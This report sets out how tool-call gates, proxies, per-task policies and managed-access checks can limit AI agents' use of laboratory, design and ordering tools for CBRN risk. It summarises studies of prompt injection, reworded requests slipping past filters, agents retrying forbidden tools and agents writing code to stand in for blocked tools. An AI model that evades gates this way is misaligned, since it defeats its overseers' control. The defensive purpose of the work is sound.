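Writing the policy into the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow it would take less work. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested this approach in May 2026 with ordinary business software. The test had 507 tools for payments, messaging, analytics and similar work, and 200 requests designed to get an agent to use a tool from another department. One request pushed an analytics agent to issue a refund.

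Three models each handled all 200 requests under three conditions. In the unfiltered condition, the model received both departments' tools without guidance. In the prompted condition, it received the same tools, a list of those it was allowed to use, and an instruction to call no others. In the last condition, a proxy (a gate between the model and the tools) removed the unauthorised tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows the share of requests for which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

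| Model | Unfiltered | Prompted | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The prompt helped two of the models a great deal but Qwen only a little, leaving 37% of the adversarial attempts with Qwen unblocked. Uppala tested only one prompt, judging it the strongest practical one, and a better prompt might block more. The zeros in the last column follow from the design and would hold for any model, because a model cannot pick a tool missing from its list, and the proxy checks each call again in case the model names one that isn't on the list.

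The figures without the proxy probably overstate how often this would happen in normal use, because Uppala's main test forced the models to choose a tool every time. In a follow-up that let them decline, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy, even when the prompt was its only restriction. The figure for Llama was 13%. An instruction may therefore work well with one model and badly with another, so an organisation that relied on instructions would have to retest them whenever it changed models.

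The proxy's guarantee has conditions too. Uppala assumes that the system issuing the agents' credentials is trustworthy, that nobody has tampered with the list of tools, and that the agent cannot hand its work to another agent with broader permissions. Every tool must also be labelled correctly, because the proxy relies on the labels.

The experiment did not test CBRN content. Its tools belonged to separate departments, so a call from an analytics agent to a payments tool was wrong whatever its arguments. A biologist, however, may well have permission to use a protein-design service, and the risk then depends on what she enters. The experiment is good evidence for enforcing tool permissions outside the model, but it doesn't show whether a gate can distinguish hazardous from harmless calls to a permitted tool.

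Hiding tools also affects ordinary work. Uppala gave the models 140 legitimate requests as well. When the proxy replaced the prompt, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.1% and Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy blocked no authorised calls, but the models chose differently from a shorter list. Refusing calls to visible tools can waste effort. In the Sapien tests, some agents kept requesting a tool they were not allowed to use until they reached a limit of 200 retries. But researchers can find out that a visible tool exists and whom to ask for access. It is reasonable to hide the tools that a role never needs and show those for which the user could get approval, with a check at the time of the call in both cases.

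### Default deny and blocklists

A blocklist names what the gate stops and lets everything else through, while default deny stops everything the rules don't explicitly allow. For tool names, default deny is clearly better because it also blocks tools added later.

The same choice comes up inside individual rules. NOMOS has "forbidden" rules, which block a call while some condition holds, and "precondition" rules, which block a call until some condition holds. They behave differently when information is missing. Under the rule "block orders for restricted items", an order goes through if nobody has recorded whether the item is restricted. Under the rule "allow orders only for items that the biologist has approved", a blank record stops the order. CBRN rules should be preconditions wherever the work can tolerate the extra blocked calls.

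Allowlists are impractical for content, because nobody can list every harmless paper or search term in advance. Blocklists such as the schedules of controlled chemicals therefore remain useful, although they miss hazards that nobody has listed.

Approving tools by name is also not enough. Sigdel and Baral replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, with deliberate misuse added, under five policies of increasing strictness. Across 225 runs, a policy that only allowed or denied whole tools prevented none of the misuse, which mostly consisted of bad arguments to permitted tools. Limits on arguments and on the number of calls raised prevention to 59.7%, and approvals and output filtering raised it to 68.1%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% to 13.3% and then 6.7%. The tools were simulated, no language model took part, and nearly two-thirds of the tasks failed even with no policy,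 so the exact figures would not apply to a laboratory. The results still fit the hospital's problem, where most of the hazard is in the arguments and every limit on arguments blocks some legitimate work.

### Letting a model judge the content

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and leaves a reason that an auditor can read. It is also fast, and the fixed checks in Sapien took less than a millisecond each. A language model can consider what a text means, which a fixed rule cannot, but it is slower and less predictable. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model checks every call that would change something, their simulations took 74% longer on average.

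A judging model can also be misled by the text it reads. Sapien limits the damage by asking the model one narrow yes/no question, such as whether an email is a fair summary of a particular document, and by showing it only the text it needs. More importantly, the model's answer can only add a restriction. If the model wrongly answers yes, the fixed rules about tools, order and recipients still apply. A CBRN gate could work the same way. Fixed rules would determine who may use a tool, and the model could only block calls that those rules allow.

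IBM's policy system for its CUGA agent runs checks at five points, from the user's request to the final answer. The check on the request uses keywords and similarity of meaning. In a staged demonstration in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026), a reworded request gets past that check, but a separate approval step pauses the resulting destructive call. The demonstration does not measure how often either check would work, but it gives a good reason not to make a filter on wording the only barrier.

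In the *LivePI* benchmark, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a layered defence against a different threat, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. They ran an agent on a virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, and tried 169 attacks. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 10.7% to 29.6% of the time, depending on which of five models the agent used.

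Their defence has two layers. A filter first scans the incoming text for suspicious instructions. A gate then applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it for review. The gate uses the tool's name and arguments, an assessment of what the call would do, the filter's findings and the state of the session, so it can treat a command that lists some files differently from one that sends them to a stranger. With seven rules written for the test environment added to the standard ones, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. During a separate set of ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 calls for review and blocked one.

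The gate interrupted only nine of 899 calls, but Zhao and colleagues caution against generalising from this result. They wrote the rules for the attacks they were testing, ran the defended test on only one model, and did not write custom rules for many of the tools in the ordinary tasks. The 0% is also correct only if a person would have refused every attack that the gate sent to them. A laboratory that uses sensitive tools in its daily work would see more interruptions.

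LivePI's attacker is an outsider who tries to turn the agent against its user. Much of the research on tool-call policies addresses the same threat and aims to keep an agent doing what its user wants. For CBRN hazards, the user's own request may be the problem, and a defence that works against hijacking may not block it.

### A policy for each task

A standing policy applies to every task, so it has to permit whatever any legitimate task might need. Tiffany and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose Sapien, in which a language model writes a narrower policy for each request before the agent starts work. The model is given only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious web page cannot influence the policy. Each policy specifies which sequences of tool calls are allowed. For the lactase request, it might allow any number of literature searches, then one call to fetch the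 enzyme's record, and then a design call that must use that record as its input. Tiffany and colleagues call such a policy "stateful" because what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done.

They tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks. A simpler policy that only listed the tools each task could use ruled out 83% to 87%. The gap was much wider on Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks where the attackers' goals needed the same tools as the real work. Sapien ruled out 62% to 85% of those attacks, while the simple lists ruled out 22% to 35%.

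Agents under Sapien completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. The main drawback was delay, as writing the policy and checking calls raised the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds. Short tasks slowed down proportionally more.

Sapien does not judge whether a request is acceptable, which Tiffany and colleagues say is outside its purpose. Someone who asked for something hazardous would get a policy fitted to that task. A per-task policy therefore cannot replace a standing one for CBRN material, but it could be useful within one. The standing policy would set the outer limits, and the per-task policy would narrow them to what the lactase project needs.

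Yu and colleagues found another weakness of writing a policy for each task when they compared Progent, an earlier system that does this, with their own system, NOMOS, which uses a standing policy. On the same 16 banking tasks with the same model, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without a defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. In every attack that got past Progent, the user's request had not named the recipient's account, so a policy based on the request gave no account to check the payment against. NOMOS had a general rule that the agent may pay only people whom the user has named or paid before, but this rule also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. Agents completed more of the ordinary tasks under NOMOS (70.8%, compared with 62.5%), though with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance.

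### Turning a written policy into rules

Many laboratories already have a biosafety manual or an export-control policy, but somebody has to translate it into rules. A person who writes the rules by hand understands them but also has to keep them up to date. NOMOS automates most of the translation. A program splits the document into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts at proposing rules for each clause, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. The program then checks the proposals against the tools' technical descriptions, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that appear in most of the five attempts. After that, the gate runs without a language model.

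The model proposed 79 rules from an airline's customer-service policy, of which 10 survived. Defects would have stopped 37% of the 79 from working properly, as well as 13% of the 53 rules it proposed from a retailer's policy. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone.

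These checks find rules that cannot work, but they miss working rules that block the wrong calls. For example, the system turned a telephone company's instruction to confirm that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a rule that blocked payment requests when the bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over old transcripts, where the faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. Any organisation can test a new policy the same way on last month's logs. The method is good at revealing false blocks but much less useful for finding hazardous calls that a policy fails to block, since ordinary logs should contain few or none.

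With the repaired rules, the share of changes to airline bookings and customer records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. For the retailer, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The harm to ordinary work varied a lot. In one set of workplace-chat tasks, a single correction stopped the last attacks still getting through (15 of 105) but cut the completion of ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

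Much of this may not carry over to a biosafety manual. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" is easy to translate because every booking has a field for the fare, but no database has a field for "research that could cause serious harm". People also have to write the list of conditions before NOMOS can use them, and most of the difficulty with CBRN hazards lies in writing that list. A biosafety officer who wants enforceable rules should write clauses about named datasets, roles and approvals, which the gate can look up, and leave questions of purpose to a human reviewer.

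### Checks in chemistry and drug-discovery agents

Scientific agents had safety checks among their tools early on. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) introduced ChemCrow, an agent that combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with 18 tools, ranging from literature search to a robotic laboratory. It planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

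Three of the 18 tools dealt with safety. The first checked a substance's registry number against the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates such controls. The second checked whether a substance was officially classified as an explosive. The third summarised handling advice, and GPT-4 could fill gaps in that advice as long as it stated that it was doing so. The first tool ran automatically whenever a user asked how to make a substance or asked the robot to make it, and a match stopped the work. ChemCrow also asked the user for permission before it started the robot.

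Running the check automatically was a good decision, because a model may skip a safety tool if calling it is optional. The design still fell some way short of a tool-call policy. The automatic check covered requests to make something, but the agent also had general web search and a tool for running code. In the journal version, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe the safety guidelines as partly hard-coded and partly prompted, so some of the protection depended on GPT-4 following instructions. The person who requested a synthesis also gave permission for it, which may prevent accidents but does not stop a user with bad intentions.

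Bran and colleagues argued that extensive safeguards were not yet essential, because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of using its tools separately. That argument is in tension with their claim that the agent lowers barriers for non-experts.

Other early systems concentrated on accidents. According to *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), a chemistry agent called CLAIRify restricted the order of experimental steps and its robot's movements, partly to avoid spills, while SciGuard used a separate agent to control risks. *SciToolAgent* (2025) describes a later agent with a built-in check that flagged the toxic product of a planned reaction and warned the user to handle it carefully. Two general agent designs it was compared with had no such check. A warning helps a chemist handle a toxic product safely, but misuse needs a different response because the person warned may want that product.

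*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for drug discovery that comes closer to a policy on tools. A supervising agent divides each project among worker agents with separate roles. In strict mode, which is meant for production, software removes every tool outside a worker's role from that worker's list. A worker that searches the literature, for instance, cannot start resource-intensive simulations of how molecules bind to proteins. A permissive mode for debugging gives every worker all the tools. The system also pauses for human experts at points where the science is uncertain.

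Cao and colleagues designed these limits mainly to save resources and to stop early errors from spreading, but the same division would suit a CBRN policy. The worker that reads the open web is the most likely to come across hidden instructions, and it does not need design or ordering tools. However, separate roles do not limit what the whole project can do, because the supervisor passes results from one worker to another. The hospital's rules on risky combinations of tools should therefore apply to the whole group of agents. Ordinary users should also be unable to switch on a mode like Mozi's permissive one.

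### A small policy and four calls

The policy below is for an invented research assistant with five tools, loosely based on the hospital's inventory.

```
POLICY    research assistant, version 1

SHOW      only the tools that the user's role permits

RULE 1    literature_search, structure_prediction
          ALLOW

RULE 2    protein_design
          ALLOW   if the role is "protein engineer"
                  and the input is a record on the approved list
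          REVIEW  by the senior biologist in all other cases

RULE 3    read_file
          ALLOW   if the file is in a checked folder

RULE 4    place_order
          REVIEW  by the purchasing manager, every time

RESULTS   WITHHOLD any record that its owner has labelled restricted

DEFAULT   BLOCK

ALWAYS    write a log entry
          after a block, send the rule number and a person to contact
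```

Rule 2 accepts a record number as input and does not accept a raw sequence. The gate fetches the sequence itself, so the agent cannot label one protein as another. Here is what happens when the protein engineer's agent makes four calls for the lactase project:

| Call | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature for "heat-stable lactase" | Allow | Rule 1 |
| Design variants of record 1042, lactase | Allow | Rule 2, since both conditions hold |
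| Read a colleague's old lactase notes in an unchecked folder | Block | Rule 3 does not apply, so the default does |
| Order DNA for the best design | Review | Rule 4 |

All four calls are harmless, so the third decision is a false block. It is still the right decision, given that nobody has looked through that folder. The message gives the agent the name of the group's head, who can check the folder and add it to the list. If this happens every week, the group should finish sorting the drive.

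The fourth call shows a flaw in the policy. A purchasing manager can confirm that the order belongs to a real project and is within budget, but probably cannot assess a DNA sequence. Version 2 should send DNA orders to the senior biologist as well. Mistakes like this are easy to make when the owner of a tool automatically becomes its reviewer. Testing a draft policy on a few ordinary calls takes little effort and can catch them.

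### Tool names and free text

Every condition in this policy checks a value, such as a tool name, role, record number, folder or label, against a short list that the group controls. Fixed rules do this reliably because a value either matches an entry or does not. Under default deny, the gate blocks any tool name that is not on the list. It also ties each name to the software that runs, so the agent cannot give an approved name to a different program.

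Exact comparison also causes small failures when the same thing is written in two ways. In one Sapien test, a rule looked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the gate blocked a legitimate call. Record numbers avoid most of these problems because nobody rephrases them.

Free text is much harder. The search terms in the first call could be almost anything, and rule 1 does not check them. A rule that blocked searches containing the names of dangerous pathogens would stop a hospital doctor looking up a treatment, and it would still miss requests worded in ways its author did not anticipate. A longer list of blocked terms would catch more of those requests but also stop more doctors.

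Tools that run code are the extreme case. Tiffany and colleagues point out that the effect of a tool such as "send money" is clear from its arguments, while the effect of a tool that runs any Python program depends on what the program does, which simple checks on arguments cannot establish. They removed one such tool from the Toolathlon tests and limited the agent's use of the command line to commands that the policy specified. Even so, on both sets of tasks, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies failed to rule out depended on the meaning of some content.

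The most useful response is often to change the tool. An engineer can replace a general code runner with a few programs that each do one job, or a free-text box with a menu or a record number, as in rule 2. The hazardous part of the request then appears in a field that a fixed rule can check. The drawback is that researchers regularly need something that is not on the menu. Under rule 2, a protein engineer with a newly discovered enzyme has to wait for the senior biologist's approval, and if she works on new enzymes every day, she will need a faster way to get it.

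## Letting verified researchers through

A protein engineer who works on new enzymes every day needs quick approvals, but nothing she handles is dangerous. Other researchers need hazardous material. A vaccine team has to know which changes help a virus spread or escape immunity. Toxicologists study poisons to develop antidotes, and some of the most toxic substances are medicines in tiny doses. Medical physicists, who plan radiation treatment, work with strong radioactive sources. Nuclear safeguards inspectors check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, so they have to understand how a country might do it.

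A single rule strict enough for anonymous users would also block all four groups, and loosening it for them would give everyone access to the same material. Under managed access, the rule instead depends on who is asking and why. Somebody then has to decide what to check about each user and how much checking each tool requires.

### The NTI framework

Carter and Butchello answer both questions for biological tools in their January 2026 framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, consulted 15 more people, and discussed a draft at a workshop. Their guidance is informed judgement that has not been tested, and they present it as a starting point.

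The developer first finds the tool's type in a table that lists possible misuses for each of eight types, such as protein engineering or vaccine design. The developer then judges how far the tool could contribute to any of these misuses, considers the three factors that can raise a tool's level, and chooses a level from 1 to 4. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help, since they know what tends to hold weapons programmes back and who might attempt one. Carter and Butchello also want developers to think about risk before training a model, while there is still time to plan its release.

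The level then determines who gets access, with separate rules for people who download the model and people who use it through a hosted service.

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
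| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

From level 2 upwards, the rules are one step more lenient for hosted access than for downloads, because a host can screen inputs, flag unusual patterns of requests and ask heavy users for more information, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded and passed on. Licences can help a little. Carter and Butchello want a licence that permits sharing only with other legitimate users at level 2, and one that forbids sharing at levels 3 and 4. No standard licence with these terms exists yet.

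For example, two careful people might disagree about whether the hospital's protein-design service belongs at level 2 or level 3. Because the service is hosted, under the table's rules its users would have to show who they are and where they work at level 3 but not at level 2. If the hospital wanted its own copy, it would have to show that much even at level 2, and at level 3 it would also have to give a reason.

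An "identifiable, legitimate user" is someone whose email address or phone number somebody has checked, along with their link to a relevant institution or group. The usual evidence of that link is an institutional email address, but a reasonable explanation can also count. To establish a reason for access, the host checks identity more firmly, for example with a video call or government identification. It also looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a job at a company with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the host asks for evidence such as funding documents or proof of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

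Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order, which already screen their customers. Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those companies' checks on the riskiest orders, which often require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello chose lighter checks because a design program supplies no physical material, but they say tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight. By the same reasoning, an agent that can both design a sequence and order the DNA should face checks closer to those of a DNA company.

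### Who pays for the checks

Most of the cost initially falls on the tool's developer, who has to pay for computing, legal advice and staff to check applicants. One small international organisation in Carter and Butchello's case studies expected to spend time on every user and perhaps pay lawyers to draft data agreements. The US national laboratories they interviewed were confident they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures. An academic group about to lose its only programmer is in a much weaker position, because somebody has to keep checking users for as long as the tool is available.

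The framework would move much of this cost to funders. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly, and pay for shared platforms where one team checks users for many tools. If a platform were built around a common funder or collaboration, that team would already know many of the users. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools. Elsewhere this is only a recommendation. Until funders act on it, small developers have a financial reason to release everything openly or nothing at all.

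### Trusted access to language models

Developers of large language models run similar programmes for their own products. OpenAI requires applicants for trusted access in biology to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on behalf of their organisation or its proposed users. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, and OpenAI may ask for further documents. These checks go beyond the NTI framework's basic check of affiliation, but they assess an organisation and its proposed uses, while level 4 of the framework requires evidence of a specific project.

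OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers signs of good governance, including biosafety and security controls, before it grants "a less restricted version" of its services. The standard safeguards still apply to ordinary users, and OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards can cause a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work.

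Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is limited to users in trusted-access programmes. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable models would continue to block professional questions in biology and drug development, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with its Opus models. It was working with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version, also limited to vetted organisations, and directs life scientists to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

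Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model. A verification programme gives people with a professional need a way past the block. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* offers "adjusted safeguards", and OpenAI's wording is similarly cautious, so a laboratory should expect its agent to meet some refusals even after approval.

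Google DeepMind also vets users for access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which gives no details of who qualifies. Carter and Butchello report that anyone can use a hosted version of DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the trained model. These terms follow the pattern in the NTI table, though companies also set such terms for commercial reasons.

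### What Anthropic's account closures show

Vetting works best against applicants who have a false identity or no affiliation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five harder cases, in which the company closed the accounts of people who had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Two cases involved work that could make a virus more dangerous, one involved research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved research on toxins, largely with medical aims. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

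The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It closed their accounts because they were getting round its rules on where people may use its models, and some had obscured the purpose of their work. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes Claude as "being used to develop biological weapons", which goes further than Anthropic does. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the case was "an incredibly nuanced situation".

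Anthropic's content classifier blocked the requests that first drew attention to one of the virus projects. It let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic had intended, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use research. It argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, and that providers also need to retain some data to notice misuse.

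Anthropic runs such a programme, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The cases support the claim about classifiers, but they give less support to the idea that vetting would have resolved them, because several of these scientists apparently had real institutions and state funding behind them. The NTI framework counts funding documents and institutional support as evidence of legitimacy, and a state weapons programme could supply both. A scientist may also be sincerely mistaken about the purpose of the work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

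The more limited job of identity and purpose checks is therefore to keep out impostors and people with no scientific reason to use a tool, and to make a real person answerable for how it is used. The checks work only if the evidence comes from a source the applicant does not control, so a reviewer should call the institution on its published number, not the one on the form. Reviewers can also compare later use with the stated purpose. If someone requests access to study a vaccine and then spends three weeks on something else, the reviewer can ask about that discrepancy.

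The cases also show why it matters to give the right reason for a closure. Anthropic could establish that users had broken its access rules, but it had to judge the purpose of their research. An organisation should record rule violations separately from suspicions about purpose, because an unproven accusation of weapons research could end a career. A single blocked request is not evidence of wrongdoing, as Anthropic's usage policy makes clear. Most suspicion will fall on ordinary work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

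### The objection from scientists

Many scientists dislike managed access because it slows them down and may shut some of them out. Carter and Butchello's interviewees repeatedly raised the problem of exclusion. The usual signs of legitimacy, such as publications and a well-known employer, favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, especially in the Global South. Company programmes could make this worse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies can "piggyback" on the protocols pharmaceutical companies already have for dangerous material, but this would do little to help small laboratories that have no such protocols.

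Carter and Butchello reply that hosted access can include more people than open release does. A free download is little use to people who lack powerful computers or the skill to run the model, while a well-designed hosted service supplies the computing and removes much of the difficulty. Hosting also permits lighter checks, so at level 2 anyone can use the tool. For higher levels, they want criteria flexible enough that applicants without a publication record can give a reasonable explanation instead. One interviewee wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the decision, and another participant called for free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

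This is a good reply for the many tools at low risk levels, provided somebody pays for the hosting. It is weaker at levels 3 and 4, where a flexible criterion still depends on a reviewer in one country judging an unfamiliar institution in another. It also can't help scientists in places where a company refuses to offer its service. A virologist there can't apply for Anthropic's programme, however good her evidence. Some interviewees also doubted that foreign scientists would use a platform run by the US government, and one said that researchers might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

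The framework does less to address delay. Many interviewees thought simple registration would be enough for level 2 tools and would add little burden. Identity checks are often quick. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a general check that uses a government photo document and sometimes a live selfie, and typically takes under five minutes. Judging a project takes longer, and a shortage of qualified reviewers would lengthen the wait.

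Scientists also object that managed access conflicts with the openness of their field, since most journals and many funders expect authors to share data and tools. Carter and Butchello accept this and suggest that hosts treat peer review and reproducing a result as legitimate reasons for full access whenever possible.

### From a person to an agent

All of these checks apply to people or organisations. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees saw hosted access with basic checks as a way to keep language models and other "bots" out of a tool, but an agent working for an approved scientist is also a bot. The organisation therefore needs a way to pass the scientist's permission to the agent without passing on her other permissions.

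The safest way is to write a separate permission for each project. This one is for B. Osei, the protein engineer in the earlier log entry, whose work on new enzymes kept running into the approved list:

```
PERMISSION   41
user         B. Osei
project      heat-stable lactase
tool         protein_design (hosted version only)
inputs       registered enzymes in the lactase family
granted by   senior biologist
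expires      31 January 2027
sub-agents   same limits or narrower
```

When Osei starts a task, she logs in and chooses the project. The gate links the task to permission 41 and keeps the tool's password itself, so the agent never holds anything it could use elsewhere. At each design call, the gate checks the user, project, tool, input and date. She registers any newly discovered enzyme, and ordinary software compares its sequence with known lactases. If it matches, the gate allows the call without another approval, which removes most of her waiting. An enzyme from a different family goes to the senior biologist.

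Naming the user prevents a colleague from borrowing the agent to reach the same tool, and ends access when the named user leaves the group. Naming the project prevents an agent from combining permissions granted for different projects. Osei might have access to a restricted dataset for one project and a design tool for another, but nobody has approved using both in a single task. The expiry date makes somebody confirm that the work is still going on. The gate has to check that date at every call, because an agent that starts on Friday may still be running after the permission ends on Sunday.

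An agent must never be able to widen its own permission. It can ask for more, but the request has to go to a person with the authority to grant it. A message from another agent does not count as approval, and neither does a document stating that the project now covers a second tool. If the agent hands part of the job to a sub-agent, the gate gives the sub-agent the same permission or a narrower one.

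When a provider approves a whole organisation, the organisation can lose track of who is using the model and for which projects. OpenAI lets one person apply on behalf of several proposed users. Anthropic's free plan for scientists, which unlocks no sensitive capabilities, lets a verified head of a laboratory add the other researchers. That is a sensible way to hand out subscriptions, but a hospital with access to a less restricted model should name each person who may use it and limit its use to particular projects, as it would for any other Locked tool.

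### What a reviewer needs

Even with good permissions, some calls will need a human decision. The gate should show the reviewer who is asking, for which project, under which permission, and which rule triggered the review. It should also show the actual input and a plain description of what the tool would return or do. The agent's explanation may help, but the gate should show it separately, with a label, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe it wrongly.

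The reviewer also needs the project's recent history. Anthropic found that more sophisticated users' work could look beneficial in each exchange and show clear warning signs only in context. A reviewer would probably learn more from a list of the project's last 20 sensitive calls and the decisions on them than from a longer description of the current call. The reviewer has to understand the science too, and should not be the person who made the request or anyone whose bonus depends on it.

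No published standard appears to set how quickly reviewers should decide, but reasonable times can be estimated from the kind of work. A scientist waiting for a design to run needs an answer within an hour or so, or she will look for another tool. A DNA order takes days to arrive, so waiting until the next working day for a decision adds little delay. Access to a restricted dataset can reasonably take a week, except during an outbreak, when the hospital needs somebody on call. The agent can continue with other parts of the job in the meantime. If nobody answers, the tool call should stay blocked, and a deputy should take over when the reviewer is away.

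The number of requests also limits how well review can work. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, just under 1% of ordinary calls went to review. Even at this low rate, a laboratory whose agents make 5,000 calls a week would have about 45 to review, which would take nearly four hours at five minutes each. Reviewers with too many requests are likely to start approving them without reading them, and review then delays the work without making it any safer.

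The remedy is to turn repeated decisions into permissions. If the senior biologist has approved the same kind of lactase design ten times, she can write down what those calls had in common and let the gate allow similar ones, up to a set number and until an expiry date. Permission 41 could have started this way. Orders and Locked datasets should need a person's approval for longer, because mistakes there are harder to undo. The group can also check how often each rule leads to a refusal. If a reviewer has approved all of the last 200 requests under a rule, either the rule is catching only harmless work or she has stopped reading the requests, and somebody should check a sample to find out which.

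## What tool blocks miss, and what can cover the gaps

Permissions, reviews and argument checks work only when the agent makes a tool call that goes through them and contains enough information to judge. They fail when the model doesn't need a call, when the call contains too little information, or when the agent belongs to someone who has no such controls. More rules will not fix these problems, but an operator can still find out how exposed it is and which other safeguards it is relying on.

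### Material the model already knows

If a user asks about something the model learned in training, the model can answer without calling a tool, so the gate has nothing to check and writes no log entry.

How much this matters has changed as models have improved. A January 2024 RAND study found that the models of that time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. By July 2026, the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* described language models as able to give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. Getting from guidance to a result is still hard, as the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said in a RAND interview that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, since an attacker would still need materials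 and a lot of laboratory work.

To notice this gap, an operator has to read the agent's answers as well as its tool calls. If a report contains technical details that appear in none of the documents the tools returned, the model either learned them in training or made them up. To get a rough idea of how much the model can recall from training, the hospital group could rerun the harmless lactase project with the literature search disconnected and compare the two reports. If the second is nearly as good, blocking the search would withhold little on that subject. The test won't show how the model responds to dangerous questions, and the group shouldn't ask any to find out. The developer's published safety tests are a better source for that.

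The model's developer has to cover most of these gaps, through refusals and content classifiers. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) also lists removing hazardous information from models as a priority. Users cannot extract what a model never learned, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may partly restore what developers filtered out. Removal would also deny that knowledge to vaccine researchers.

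The operator can send the agent's final answer through a content classifier, just as the gate already checks tool results. The gate also helps when the agent tries to act on what it remembers, because ordering DNA, for example, requires a tool call even if the idea came from memory.

### Web search and code execution

Nobody can predict the worst result a web search or code runner could return, because web pages change every day and a code runner's output depends on the program the agent writes. The Conditional tier that the hospital chose for both tools therefore leaves much uncovered.

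The gap also weakens the rules on other tools. The Frontier Model Forum expects agents to get better at approximating a restricted tool's functions from published work and open-source software, which it says could undermine controls that mainly restrict individual tools or datasets. Nobody seems to have established how well such substitutes work, and the Forum wants developers to test for them. Until then, an operator should assume that blocking one design program restricts an agent less if the agent can also write code.

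A high share of calls to general tools is one sign of exposure. If nine in ten of the hospital's calls were searches and code, its careful rule on protein design would govern only a small part of what its agents do. Another sign is a blocked call followed, in the same task, by a long program that does a similar job. The agent will usually be trying to finish legitimate work, but the owner of the blocked tool should hear about it. Hazardous work split across many harmless-looking calls is harder to spot and needs monitoring across a whole project.

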